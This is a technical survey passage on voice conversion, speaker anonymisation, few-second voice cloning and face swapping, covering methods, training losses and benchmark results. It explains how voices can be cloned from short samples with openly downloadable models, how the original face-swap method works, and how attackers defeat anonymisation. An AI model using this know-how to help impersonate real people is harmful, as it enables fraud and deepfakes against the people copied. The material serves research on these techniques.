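In WavLM's features, the same speech sound from different speakers forms a tight cluster, and a simple converter called kNN-VC relies on this. It replaces each 20-millisecond slice of the source recording with the most similar slice from the target speaker's recordings. Li Xinyuan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Speech Content Factorization*, build on a method that expresses the same regularity as a matrix product:

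X ≈ C S

Here X holds the WavLM features of a recording, with one row of 1,024 numbers per slice. C holds the content, with 75 numbers per slice, and S is a matrix for the speaker. This is close to Tenenbaum and Freeman's bilinear model of fonts and letters, with the speaker in place of the font. The earlier method worked only for speakers whose recordings were used in the original calculation. Li Xinyuan and colleagues instead fit a single matrix W that turns anyone's features into content, so that C ≈ XW. About ten seconds of a new speaker's voice is then enough to estimate their S. To convert a recording, the system multiplies its content by the target speaker's S.

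They also measured how much information about the speaker remained in the code. They ran a speaker recogniser on the features of only those slices of speech in which different people made the same sound.

| Features | Equal error rate for the speaker | Equal error rate for the speech sound |
|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| ContentVec | 28.0% | 8.8% |
| Universal Speech Content Factorization | 36.4% | 11.4% |

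A good content code has a high rate in the first column and a low one in the second. ContentVec is a version of HuBERT trained to ignore the voice. The factorised code hides the speaker best, but its rate is still well short of 50 per cent. Each measurement also uses only one kind of speech sound, and someone with a whole sentence could combine the evidence from many.

The size of the code explains little of this result. When the researchers widened it from 75 numbers to 1,024, the speaker error rate fell only from 36.4 to 35.3 per cent. Narrowing it from 75 numbers to 20 raised the word error rate of converted speech from 2.7 to 4.0 per cent.

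Pitch also leaks through pretrained features. In *MaskVCT*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested five existing converters on audiobook recordings and measured how closely the output's pitch followed the source speaker's. Diff-HierVC and FACodec, which receive the source's pitch as an input, had correlations of 0.39 and 0.36. MaskGCT and FreeVC receive no pitch input but had correlations of 0.40 and 0.42, so their content features must have carried pitch information. Torres and colleagues found that some correlation is unavoidable.

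Lee and colleagues built a converter with two modes. One uses continuous features and the source's pitch contour. The other uses no pitch input and replaces the features with about eight syllable-like tokens per second. The token mode cut the pitch correlation from 0.42 to below 0.17 and increased speaker similarity from 0.865 to 0.895, but it raised the word error rate from 4.7 to 6.5 per cent. Leaked pitch can also be useful in tonal languages such as Chinese, where pitch distinguishes one word from another. Lee and colleagues observe that converters without a pitch input can handle these languages because their content features still contain pitch.

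RT-VC encodes speech as movements of the tongue, lips and jaw, which a network estimates and expresses in the coordinates of one reference speaker's mouth. The decoder receives pitch and loudness as separate inputs. To match the target's range, the system multiplies the source's pitch by the ratio of the two speakers' median pitches. This treats average pitch as part of the voice and keeps the source's pitch variation as part of the delivery. In a test with audiobook recordings, the converted speech had a word error rate of 6.7 per cent, compared with 5.1 per cent for the unconverted speech.

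### Changing the voice before encoding

Another option is to change the voice in each training recording before the encoder receives it. The encoder computes the content code from the altered recording, and the decoder learns to rebuild the original from that code and a sample of the original voice. Because the code carries the wrong voice, the decoder can succeed only by taking the voice from the sample.

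Zero-VC alters recordings with a *speaker anonymiser*, software that replaces the voice with an invented one and keeps the words. Li and colleagues compared it with two other methods, one that distorts the voice with signal processing and one that uses an existing voice converter. They first measured the altered recordings and then trained the same converter on each kind.

| Alteration | Similarity to the original speaker | Word error rate of the altered speech | Word error rate of the trained converter |
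|---|---|---|---|
| Signal processing | 0.704 | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Existing voice converter | 0.411 | 4.5% | 2.7% |
| Speaker anonymiser | 0.119 | 8.3% | 3.8% |

Weaker disguises left more of the speaker in the recording. The anonymiser removed the most of the speaker but also damaged the words the most. Even so, the converter trained with it made less than half as many errors as its altered training inputs contained. One likely reason is that the decoder was always trained to produce a clean recording. This converter also came closest to the target speaker and kept the least of the source speaker.

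Zero-VC uses its anonymiser only during training. During conversion, the encoder receives the source speaker's real voice, and the features it produces may well contain that voice. The decoder therefore probably does much of the separation, so publishing the features could still reveal the speaker.

The altered speech keeps its natural pitch and timing, so the converter can work without future audio. It processes speech in steps of 20 milliseconds, and giving it up to 80 milliseconds of future audio improved its scores by less than 3 per cent. The same addition improved the scores of a version trained without the anonymiser by more than 12 per cent.

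Matched recordings of two people saying the same sentence are expensive to collect, but a voice converter can generate *synthetic pairs*. In *From A to B to A*, Mandel and Chazan (2026) use kNN-VC to convert a real recording of speaker A into the voice of speaker B. They then train a new model to turn the synthetic recording back into the real one, with another clip of A as a guide. Because the input is always synthetic and the target is always real, the model does not learn to imitate the flaws of kNN-VC.

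With only three seconds of the target speaker's speech, kNN-VC got 43 per cent of words wrong, while the new model got 5.6 per cent wrong. The new model also had a higher speaker similarity than the four other converters at every sample length from three seconds to a minute. It got more words wrong than Vevo, a 2025 system, at every length up to 30 seconds. With ten-second samples, its word error rate was 4.9 per cent and Vevo's was 3.3 per cent.

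Several groups now train on synthetic pairs to avoid explicitly separating voice from content. In *SelfVC*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2023) trained a converter on features that still mixed the two, using examples the converter had produced itself. *MimicLM* (2026) also uses real speech as the target, on the grounds that complete disentanglement remains difficult and requires several stages of training. The typical weakness of these methods is their dependence on the tool that alters the voice. If the tool leaves traces of the speaker, the new model can learn to use them, and if it garbles words, the model trains on bad inputs.

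### Separate streams for words, delivery and voice

A *codec* compresses sound into a code and reconstructs the sound from it. Some recent codecs divide the code into streams, so a user can combine one person's words with another's delivery and a third's timbre. An early example is FACodec, the codec in NaturalSpeech 3 (2024). It has separate bottlenecks for content, prosody and acoustic detail, and uses a form of discriminator to keep each factor out of the wrong stream.

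Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Vevo*, separate words from speaking style by quantising HuBERT features with token lists of different lengths. They adjust the lengths until a short list captures mainly the words and a longer one captures both words and style. *Overview of the Amphion Toolkit (v0.2)* (2025) likens this to progressive filtering. One model then adds a style to the words, and another adds a timbre, each by following a sample recording. Zhang and colleagues trained the system on 60,000 hours of audiobooks without style labels.

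Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Discl-VC*, take content tokens from HuBERT and delete adjacent repeats, because the number of repeats shows how long the speaker held each sound. They compute separate prosody tokens from ContentVec. When they computed these from the lowest frequency bands of the recording instead, speaker similarity fell from 0.929 to 0.900 and the word error rate rose from 1.9 to 3.1 per cent. They attribute this to leakage. Because the words and voice come from the same recording during training, the system can learn to identify the speaker from the prosody tokens, and it then makes errors when the words and voice come from different people.

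Li, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *DisCo-Speech*, train three encoders side by side, for content, prosody and timbre. A speech recogniser checks that the content stream predicts the speech sounds, while the prosody stream must predict the pitch and the timbre stream must identify the speaker. A further penalty pushes the streams towards being at right angles to each other, a condition like the one Simon and colleagues assumed in their theorem. The researchers allow some overlap between prosody and content because delivery depends on the words. They set the target for that overlap at 0.01, a hundred times higher than the target for prosody and timbre.

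After separating content from prosody, DisCo-Speech merges them into one stream of 50 tokens per second, because one stream is easier for a language model to predict than several. It also trains a new decoder, because the first did not sound good enough. In a conversion test with 60 expressive recordings and 28 target speakers, the codec had the highest speaker similarity of four systems, at 0.611 against 0.602 for Vevo, and also followed the source's pitch most closely. The separation makes the codec less accurate when it only stores and restores speech. The restored recordings had a word error rate of 3.4 per cent, compared with 2.0 per cent for the originals and 2.5 per cent for the best codec that did not try to separate the factors.

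Strong emotion is a difficult case because it changes timbre as well as pitch and rhythm. Li and colleagues asked ten listeners to compare DisCo-Speech with IndexTTS 2, which copies emotion from one recording and timbre from another. For emotional speech, DisCo-Speech received more votes for timbre (42.5 against 33.7 per cent), while IndexTTS 2 received slightly more for delivery (38.5 against 36.0 per cent). They suggest that IndexTTS 2 reproduces emotion strongly partly because it also copies some timbre from the emotion recording.

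TTSonic also uses one stream of tokens for words and delivery, plus a separate speaker embedding. It trained the tokens in two stages, first for speech recognition only and then also for rebuilding sound. The second stage raised the rebuilt speech's similarity to the original speaker from 0.687 to 0.705 in English. It made conversion slightly worse, with similarity falling from 0.610 to 0.597 and the word error rate rising from 2.7 to 3.1 per cent. Both changes would be expected if training to rebuild sound put some of the speaker's voice back into the tokens, though the differences are small and listeners found the second version more natural.

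### Comparing recent converters

TTSonic was trained only on matched pairs, but it converts speech about as well as systems built for conversion. It is hard to say which current converter is best because each study uses its own recordings, speech recogniser and speaker recogniser. Four studies from 2026 tested an older converter, Seed-VC, alongside their own, and their results for it show how much a converter's scores depend on the test.

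| New system | New system: word error rate | New system: similarity | Seed-VC: word error rate | Seed-VC: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TTSonic*, English | 3.2% | 0.67 | 2.7% | 0.57 |
| Zero-VC, Li and colleagues | 4.0% | 0.52 | 2.5% | 0.42 |
| Content factorisation, Li Xinyuan and colleagues | 2.7% | 0.52 | 6.2% | 0.53 |
| Synthetic pairs, Mandel and Chazan, ten-second sample | 4.9% | 0.71 | 4.2% | 0.58 |

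Seed-VC's word error rate ranges from 2.5 to 6.2 per cent across the rows, and the studies used different versions of it, so comparisons are only meaningful within a row. In three of the four rows, the new system sounds more like the target speaker but makes more word errors. In the fourth, which covers the Chinese recordings in TTSonic's test, it did better on both measures, with a word error rate of 1.9 per cent and a similarity of 0.78.

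At these error rates, the words come through nearly intact. The similarity scores are averages for read or fairly clean speech, and they do not show whether a listener would mistake the voice for the real person's.

### Speaker anonymisation

People also remove the speaker from speech to protect privacy. A call centre might want an outside company to analyse what its customers say and how they feel without revealing who they are. An anonymiser replaces each voice with that of a *pseudo-speaker*, who may not exist. This is a form of voice conversion. *LiveAnon* (2026), for example, converts every recording to the voice of one fixed speaker, using a three-second sample. Anonymisation succeeds only if nobody can link the output to the original speaker, whereas ordinary voice conversion is meant to make the output resemble the target.

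The VoicePrivacy Challenge, a contest that began in 2020, provides the standard test. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2024 edition, for which participants designed 36 systems. Each system had to hide the voice while keeping the words and the emotion. It also had to process each recording separately, either choosing a new pseudo-speaker each time or using the same one for everybody. The organisers' baseline systems cover most of the methods above. One changes the speaker embedding and regenerates the speech, another turns the recording into a phonetic transcript and synthesises speech from it, and others use codecs or quantised features from a speech recogniser.

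The test is a contest between a user, who shares anonymised recordings, and an attacker, who has other recordings of the people in question and tries to match them. Researchers distinguish three attackers by what they know:

- An *ignorant* attacker uses an ordinary speaker recogniser and does not adapt to the anonymiser.
- A *lazy-informed* attacker runs the known recordings through the same anonymiser, so that both sides have had the same treatment, but still uses a recogniser trained on normal speech.
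- A *semi-informed* attacker also trains the recogniser on anonymised speech.

The 2024 contest used the semi-informed attacker. For each system, the attacker anonymised 364 hours of speech from 921 people and trained a new recogniser on it. The attacker then tested the recogniser on 997 pairs of recordings from the same speaker and 20,653 pairs from different speakers. A higher equal error rate meant better privacy. The organisers sorted systems into classes with minimum equal error rates of 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, and ranked the systems in each class by how well they kept the words and the emotion.

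At an equal error rate of 10 per cent, the attacker would correctly match about 897 of the 997 same-speaker pairs and wrongly match about 2,065 different-speaker pairs, so 30 per cent of the claimed matches would be right. At 40 per cent, only about 7 per cent would be right, not much better than the 4.6 per cent expected from random guessing. An attacker with many recordings of the same person could combine them and do better.

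A high error rate shows only that one attacker failed, and a discriminator has the same limitation during training. Tomashenko and colleagues report that the error rates of the 2024 systems dropped sharply when participants in a follow-up contest designed stronger attacks. According to *Listen to the Features* (2026), the 2026 edition still assumes a semi-informed attacker, but the attacker's recogniser is first trained on a large collection of voice-converted speech. *LiveAnon* therefore reports its 2024 and 2026 error rates separately and warns against comparing them. An apparent fall in privacy between editions may only reflect a stronger attacker.

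*Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure* (2026) instead ranks a set of known speakers by their similarity to an anonymised recording and records how often the right person comes first. In original speech, pitch and the pronunciation of individual sounds each help to identify the speaker, though less than a speaker embedding does. Anonymisation usually hides the right person from an attacker who uses an ordinary recogniser, but the right person comes first more often when the attacker retrains the recogniser on anonymised speech.

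Tomashenko and colleagues found that attackers can still identify speakers from the length of speech sounds and other cues besides timbre. An anonymiser that changes only timbre preserves a speaker's pace, which is partly a personal trait. The anonymiser in Zero-VC keeps timing and pitch movement by design, which helps in training a converter but may make it a weaker disguise. Removing those cues would also remove some of the emotion that the contest requires systems to keep.

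The words can identify a speaker too. Someone who mentions their employer, their street or an unusual illness reveals a lot about who they are, however well the software disguises their voice. A friend may recognise them from a favourite phrase. Tomashenko and colleagues note that full protection would also require hiding specific content and background sounds, but the contest covers only the voice. *The Impact of Side Information on Voice Privacy* (2026) models attackers who also know the small census area where a speaker lives and the size of the household. The attackers succeed if they can narrow the recordings down to exactly one person.

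## Copying a voice from a short sample

A converter that looks up each voice in a table, like the one by Shaham and colleagues, cannot copy a voice that isn't in the table. To copy a new voice, a system needs a recording of it. The system can summarise the recording as a speaker embedding, or use it as a *prompt* and generate audio that continues in the same voice. Cloning from text is easier than voice conversion in one respect, because the new words come as text, which contains no voice. The system only has to separate the voice from the words in the sample.

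### Training a network to tell speakers apart

Speaker embeddings come from networks trained for *speaker verification*, the task of deciding whether two recordings come from the same person. The training data must show which recordings share a speaker, but it needs no transcripts. *Generalized End-to-End Loss for Speaker Verification* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduced GE2E, a widely used loss for this task. A loss is a number that training tries to make as small as possible.

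Each training step uses ten clips from each of 64 people. The network turns clip i of speaker j into a list of numbers, e_ji, scaled to length 1. The average of speaker k's lists is that speaker's *centroid*, c_k. The similarity between a clip and a centroid is

S_ji,k = w · cos(e_ji, c_k) + b

where cos is the cosine, the same measure that gives the speaker similarity score. The network learns w and b, which start at 10 and −5. The loss for one clip is

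L(e_ji) = −S_ji,j + log Σ_k exp(S_ji,k)

The first term shrinks as the clip moves towards its own speaker's centroid. The second grows as the clip approaches any centroid, and the nearest centroids count most. When researchers compare a clip with its own speaker's centroid, they leave that clip out of the centroid's average, because otherwise they would partly be comparing it with itself.

Suppose there are two speakers, Ana and Ben, and each embedding has two numbers. One of Ana's clips has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), Ana's centroid is (0.6, 0.8) and Ben's is (1, 0). The clip's cosine with Ana's centroid is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, and its cosine with Ben's is 0.8. Multiplying each cosine by 10 and subtracting 5 gives similarities of 4.6 and 3.0, and the loss is 0.18. If further training lowers the cosine with Ben's centroid to 0.2, the loss falls to 0.0005. If the original two cosines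 were swapped, putting the clip closer to Ben's centroid, the loss would be 1.78.

Ana's clips contain different sentences, so the network can group them only by ignoring the words. This fits the theorem by Szabó and colleagues that examples sharing a factor are enough to recover that factor. But training doesn't push the network to discard anything else that Ana's clips share. If she always records on the same phone, the sound of the phone also helps to group her clips.

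Wan and colleagues trained their network on about 36 million clips from 18,000 people. Its equal error rate on 1,000 other people was 3.55 per cent, compared with 4.06 per cent for a network trained to name each speaker.

### Generating speech from an embedding

In *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (2018), Jia, Zhang and colleagues at Google used a network trained with this loss to control a speech generator. Their system had three parts, which they trained separately. The first computed an embedding of 256 numbers from the sample, the second turned text and the embedding into a spectrogram, and the third turned the spectrogram into sound. During training, the second part received the embedding of the same recording it had to reproduce, so it needed transcripts but no speaker labels.

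Listeners rated how similar the speakers in two recordings sounded, on a scale from 1 to 5. Pairs of real recordings of the same person scored 4.67, and pairs from different people of the same gender scored 2.25. Clones of people outside the training data scored 3.28, which Jia and colleagues describe as between "moderately similar" and "very similar".

Longer samples helped only up to a point. The rating rose from 2.85 with one second of speech to 3.31 with three seconds, but was 3.18 with ten. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the embedding's small size. The system also computes an embedding for each overlapping 0.8-second window and averages them, which preserves features that stay constant through the clip and blurs those that change.

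The number of people in the embedding network's training data mattered more. Jia and colleagues used a separate speaker recogniser to check whether clones matched their targets. Its equal error rate was 16.6 per cent with an embedding network trained on 1,200 people and 5.1 per cent with one trained on 18,000, although the first network was also smaller. For genuine recordings it was 0.9 per cent.

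The embedding network was trained only on North American speakers, and the system sometimes gave British speakers a different accent. The clones also sometimes imitated the sample's delivery, so the embedding did not fully separate voice from prosody. Replacing the embedding with a random list of numbers produced a voice that belonged to nobody in the training data. An anonymiser could use such a voice as a pseudo-speaker.

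### Continuing a recording

A prompted system has no separate step that summarises the voice. VALL-E, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, built at Microsoft, was the first well-known example. It works from a three-second sample:

1. A codec divides each second of the sample into 75 slices and describes each slice with eight tokens, from coarse to fine. Three seconds become 225 slices, or 1,800 tokens.
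2. The system lists the speech sounds in the sample's transcript, followed by those in the new text.
3. A language model receives this list and the coarsest token of each slice in the sample. It computes a probability for each of the 1,024 possible next tokens, and the system draws one at random according to these probabilities.
4. The model adds the token to the sequence and predicts the next one, until it produces a token that marks the end. Four seconds of new speech take 300 rounds.
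5. A second model fills in the other seven tokens of every new slice, one level of detail at a time, using the sample's tokens as a guide.
6. The codec's decoder turns the new slices into sound.

Wang and colleagues trained the system on 60,000 hours of audiobooks from about 7,000 readers, without speaker labels. In a training recording, the same person keeps talking in the same room, so the best guess for the next token continues the same voice. The system learns to copy voices because copying improves its predictions.

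Their tests show that the text mainly affects word accuracy and the sample mainly affects speaker similarity. Removing the sample from the first model's input cut speaker similarity from 0.585 to 0.236 but left the word error rate at 5.9 per cent. They tested the second model separately, giving it correct coarse tokens. Adding the speech sounds to its input cut the word error rate from 19.6 to 3.0 per cent and barely changed similarity. Adding the sample then raised similarity from 0.541 to 0.732.

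VALL-E also copied the anger in an angry sample and the echo in an echoing one, although Wang and colleagues support this with example recordings rather than measurements. Unlike Jia and colleagues' system, it kept improving with longer samples. On a collection of accented speakers, its similarity score was 0.382 with three seconds of speech, 0.423 with five and 0.484 with ten. Part of this gain comes from the measure, since the score for genuine recordings also rose with longer samples, from 0.546 to 0.620.

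### Filling in a gap

Other prompted systems generate the whole passage at once with *flow matching*. Training starts from a real spectrogram x₁ and random noise x₀ of the same size, and mixes them:

x_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁

where t is a random number between 0 and 1. The network receives the mixture and learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the real recording. If one value is 0.2 in the noise and 1.0 in the recording, the halfway mixture is 0.6 and the correct answer is 0.8. To generate speech, the system starts from noise, asks the network for a direction, takes a small step that way and repeats.

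*F5-TTS* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2024) treats voice copying as filling a gap. In training, the network had to rebuild a hidden 70 to 100 per cent of each spectrogram from whatever remained visible and the full transcript. To clone a voice, the system treats the sample as the visible part and the speech for the new sentence as the gap. It estimates the gap's length from the number of letters, so if a four-second sample contains 50 letters and the new text has 100, the gap is eight seconds long. Once the gap is filled, the system discards the sample and turns the rest into sound.

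*Cross-Lingual F5-TTS 2* (2026) explains that the sample's transcript has two functions. It is part of the model's text input, and it sets the length of the new speech. A missing transcript is a problem for both functions, and so is a sample in another language, since languages differ in how many letters they use per second of speech.

In *X-Voice*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed the need for a transcript of the sample in two stages. They first trained an ordinary flow-matching system and used it to generate 10,000 hours of speech. They then continued training with these synthetic clips as the samples and hid their transcripts, so the model had to learn to use the voice in a sample from its audio alone.

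### What an embedding copies and what a prompt copies

Qwen3-TTS, a speech generator from the Chinese company Alibaba, can clone a voice by either method, so the two can be compared within one model. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) tested it on four kinds of English speech. They had the model speak the text of a real utterance, using a different utterance as its voice sample, and compared the result with the real recording. Their scores run from 0 to 100. The voice score combines the similarity of speaker embeddings with how often sounds such as breaths occur, and the timing score reflects the clip's length and how much of it is speech.

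| Type of speech | Voice, prompt | Voice, embedding | Timing, prompt | Timing, embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 80.2 | 61.5 | 33.2 | 42.4 |
| Meetings | 52.2 | 43.6 | 15.7 | 23.7 |
| Acted emotional dialogue | 32.9 | 34.5 | 25.9 | 37.2 |
| Air-traffic radio | 31.6 | 34.4 | 21.5 | 24.1 |

The prompt copied the voice better from audiobooks and meetings. The embedding did slightly better with the short emotional samples and the noisy radio recordings. The embedding also gave better timing for all four kinds of speech, which seems to contradict the developers' statement that prompting preserves prosody better. Both may be true. People do not say every sentence at the same pace, so a prompted model can reproduce the pace of the sample faithfully and still get the timing wrong.

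Prompts also do not carry over everything in the background. The three listeners in the study said they could recognize real recordings by other people's voices, radio beeps, breathing and microphone noise, which the clones lacked. VALL-E does copy echo, which suggests that a prompted system copies steady properties of a recording more readily than occasional sounds. Whether prompts carry over accents is less certain. Listeners gave VALL-E a lower similarity rating for a collection with many accents (3.81 out of 5) than for audiobooks (4.38), which Wang and colleagues attribute to the lack of accented speakers in its training data. Sun and colleagues add that speech generators may pronounce common words consistently but switch accent on rare ones.

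### Current systems

*Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (January 2026) described a model that was trained on more than five million hours of recordings and can clone a voice in ten languages from three seconds of speech. It can start speaking about a tenth of a second after it receives text, fast enough for a live conversation. In its developers' tests, the main version's word error rate ranged from 0.9 per cent in Chinese and English to 3.8 per cent in Japanese. It scored higher on speaker similarity than the commercial systems MiniMax and ElevenLabs in all ten languages. In English it scored 0.775, against 0.756 for MiniMax and 0.613 for ElevenLabs.

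X-Voice covers 30 languages and has about a quarter as many parameters as Qwen3-TTS. Xu and colleagues report that it clones voices across languages about as well. *Confucius4-TTS* (August 2026) covers 14 languages and also works without a transcript of the sample. Supplying a transcript makes the cloned voice more similar to the sample but causes slightly more errors. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (July 2026) tests cloning in 16 languages, including Arabic, Thai, Malay and Tagalog.

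Anyone can download the trained weights of the recent speech generators F5-TTS, Qwen3-TTS, Confucius4-TTS, VoxCPM2 and dots.tts. A company that runs a cloning service can refuse a request or close an account, but it has no such control over copies of a model that people run on their own computers.

*TTSonic* compares its system with many others on a standard English test. Some of the scores come from other publications, so small differences may not be meaningful. Auk, in the last row, is another 2026 speech generator.

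| Speech | Word error rate | Speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine recordings | 2.1% | 0.734 |
| F5-TTS | 2.0% | 0.647 |
| MiniMax-Speech | 1.7% | 0.692 |
| Qwen3-TTS | 1.2% | 0.717 |
| *TTSonic* | 1.7% | 0.717 |
| VoxCPM2 | 1.8% | 0.753 |
| dots.tts | 1.3% | 0.768 |
| Auk | 1.0% | 0.788 |

Every system in the table produced speech that a recogniser transcribed more accurately than genuine recordings, and three scored higher on similarity than genuine recordings of the same person. The similarity score reflects more than the person's voice because it compares the clone with the sample. A clone can copy the sample's mood, microphone and room, while a second genuine recording may differ in all of them.

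Similarity scores are also a poor guide to whether a clone is convincing. F5-TTS had the highest voice similarity score of the five systems that Baroudi and colleagues tested on meeting recordings, but listeners mistook its clones for the real recording only 1 per cent of the time. Results also depended more on the type of speech, which explained 63 per cent of the variation in overall scores, than on the choice of system, which explained 15 per cent.

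A noisy sample is harder to copy. In tests by TTSonic's developers using samples with background noise, TTSonic scored 0.369 for similarity and CosyVoice 3, an earlier system, scored 0.299. Both still got fewer than 2 per cent of the words wrong, so the noise mostly affected the voice.

### Whether cloning needs disentanglement

Voice cloning does not require splitting speech into separate codes for the speaker and the words. VALL-E's tokens mix the words, the voice and the room, F5-TTS uses ordinary spectrograms, and neither has a component designed to remove the speaker from the words. Both produce new words in the sampled voice because the text specifies the words and the training task rewards a consistent voice.

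TTSonic is at the other extreme. It keeps its speaker embedding separate from the tokens for words and delivery, and its decoder can also take the voice from the sample's spectrogram, which supplies finer detail. Qwen3-TTS falls in between. The first of its 16 token layers carries mainly the words, and the other 15 add acoustic detail. TTSonic and Qwen3-TTS have the same English similarity in the table, so explicit separation does not by itself produce a closer copy.

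A system that separates voice from content cannot copy a voice well without a good source for it. Wang and colleagues tested GSLM, an older system that generates speech from HuBERT tokens, which discard most information about the speaker's voice. Its output scored 0.126 for similarity to the target speaker, compared with 0.580 for VALL-E.

Explicitly separating the speaker's voice from the words may allow cloning with a smaller model and less training data. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Lightweight and Stable Zero-Shot TTS with Self-Distilled Representation Disentanglement*, trained a small generator largely on synthetic pairs produced by an earlier version. It had 22.5 million parameters and 531 hours of training data, compared with 414 million parameters and more than 170,000 hours for the first CosyVoice. It scored 0.73 on voice similarity against CosyVoice's 0.84, but got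 about half as many characters wrong. The comparison does not isolate the effect of separation, since the systems differ in many other ways and CosyVoice also uses tokens trained to capture the words.

Implicit separation can fail when the transcript of the sample contains an error. Baroudi and colleagues replaced one word in the transcript and left the audio unchanged. The share of clips they flagged for repeated or invented speech rose from 1.1 to 14.4 per cent, and reached 65 per cent when the transcript had only three words. Their test flags clips that run too long, and an audit found real faults in only 54 of 100 flagged clips, so the true rates are lower. But in 7 per cent of all clips, the replacement word could be heard in the new speech, usually near the beginning, because the model had treated it as part of what it was supposed to say. An embedding avoids this error because it needs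 no transcript.

Separate codes matter most when a user wants to control voice and delivery independently. A prompted system copies both from the same sample, so a calm recording tends to produce a calm clone. *FC-TTS* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) conditions its generator on two recordings, one for timbre and one for style, so that users can combine one person's voice with another's delivery. Li and colleagues designed DisCo-Speech for the same purpose.

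## Changing who or what a picture shows

Image systems, like voice converters, keep some aspects of their input and replace others. Engineers usually have to train these systems without examples of the correct result, because no real photograph shows one person with another person's face.

### One encoder and two decoders

The original 2017 face-swap method trains one shared encoder and a separate decoder for each of two people, A and B. Its inventor never published a paper on it, but *MesoNet* (Afchar, Nozick and colleagues, 2018) gives the details. The encoder reduces each picture from 12,288 numbers (64 by 64 pixels with three colour values each) to a code of 1,024.

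To put B's face into a video of A, the software finds A's face in each frame and aligns it to a standard position. It then passes the face through the shared encoder and B's decoder, and blends the result back into the frame.

The method works because each decoder draws only one person. The weights of B's decoder can store B's constant features, such as the jaw and the shape of the eyes, but the light, position and expression change from picture to picture, so they must come from the code. The encoder applies the same operations to both people, so it tends to give A's smile and B's smile similar codes. When B's decoder receives the code for A's smile, it draws B smiling.

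The training doesn't guarantee this. The system has no discriminator, and the code has plenty of room to store identity. During training, B's decoder never receives a code computed from a picture of A, so the swap works only if the two people's codes overlap and match correctly. A's smile could in principle share a code with B's frown, as in the yes/no example. Developers make a successful swap more likely by distorting the training faces at random, which, according to *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (2020), helps the network fit a person's identity to any face shape.

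The size of the code involves the same trade-off as the bottleneck in a voice converter. Afchar and colleagues report that a small code loses fine detail, so the swapped face often looks slightly blurred. A larger code keeps more detail, but the result starts to resemble the face it was supposed to replace. The method also struggled when something covered part of the face, and training took several days on ordinary processors for each pair of people.

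### Supplying the identity as an embedding

Most later face swappers take the identity from an embedding instead of a decoder's weights, a design that *ID-Eraser* (2026) describes as dominant. An influential early version, *FaceShifter* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2019), could swap any two faces after being trained once.

FaceShifter computes the source person's embedding with a network already trained to recognise faces. A second encoder describes the target picture, which supplies the pose, expression, light and background. Its code consists of eight grids of numbers, from coarse to fine, because these factors depend on location and a single list of numbers would lose too much of that detail. At each level, the generator combines the two codes:

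h = (1 − M) · A + M · I

A comes from the target picture, I from the source's embedding, and M is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 at each location. Where M is 0.9, nine-tenths of the result comes from the identity. The network learns the mask, and the researchers expected it to favour identity around the eyes, mouth and face contour.

Since no photograph shows the correct swap, the training combines four partial checks:

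- An identity loss, 1 − cos(z(Y), z(X)), compares the embedding of the output Y with that of the source picture X.
- An attribute loss compares the attribute codes of the output and the target picture.
- A reconstruction loss applies when the source and target are the same picture, in which case the output should match it exactly.
- A discriminator checks whether the output looks like a real photograph.

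With the reconstruction loss alone, the generator could ignore the embedding and copy the target picture, much as the voice converter trained only on reconstruction mostly copied its input. The identity loss penalises this copying, but nothing in the training forbids the attribute code from carrying traces of the target's identity. Li and colleagues' survey of face swapping describes later systems that address this kind of leakage. Some add losses that remove identity from the attribute code, and others use an information bottleneck to remove everything except identity from the embedding.

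FaceShifter also handles objects in front of the face, such as strands of hair or a hanging chain. If the first network receives the same picture as both source and target, its output should match the input, but these objects often vanish. A second network uses the difference between the input and output to locate and restore them.

The survey also tested 14 face swappers on newly recorded videos of 1,291 people. It measured identity in two ways. *ID similarity* is the cosine between the embeddings of the swapped face and the source face. *ID retrieval* compares the swapped face with every source face and records how often the closest one belongs to the right person. In 4,500 swaps between people of the same ethnic group, the best system had a retrieval rate of 96.9 per cent and a similarity of 0.73. FaceShifter reached 66.4 per cent and 0.44, and two systems had retrieval rates below 16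 per cent. When the pose, expression or light varied, the best system's retrieval rate fell only to 95.1 per cent, but FaceShifter's fell to 56.1 per cent.

These scores need to be read alongside measures of what the swap preserved, such as pose and expression. A system that returned the target picture unchanged would preserve both perfectly but fail completely on identity. The system that best preserved head pose had a pose error of 2.1 but an ID similarity of only 0.61, while the system that best preserved identity had a pose error of 2.8. Many face swappers are also trained against a face recogniser, so a recogniser's score may overstate how much the result looks like the person to a human viewer.

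### Changing one attribute with a discriminator

Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues (2017), in *Fader Networks*, used the discriminator method to change features such as glasses, a smile or apparent age. The condition is a label such as "glasses" or "no glasses" in place of the speaker's name. The encoder and decoder train together to minimise

‖D(E(x), y) − x‖² − λ · log P(1 − y | E(x))

where x is the picture and y its label, coded as 0 or 1. As in the voice case, the first term is the reconstruction error and the second rewards the encoder when the discriminator guesses wrongly. P(1 − y | E(x)) is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the wrong label.

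Without the second term, the code would show whether the person wears glasses, so the decoder would learn to ignore the label, and changing it would do nothing. If λ is too large, the code loses detail and the pictures blur, while if λ is too small, changing the label has little effect. Lample and colleagues started with λ at zero and raised it to 0.0001 over the first 500,000 training steps, and they found this gradual increase critical. The training labels are only 0 or 1, but a user can enter values in between to adjust how strongly the attribute appears.

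The researchers asked people whether the edited pictures were real photographs and which attributes they showed.

| Attribute changed | Judged a real photograph | Showed the requested attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Mouth open or closed | 79.0% | 66.2% |
| Smile | 31.4% | 97.1% |
| Glasses | 45.3% | 76.6% |

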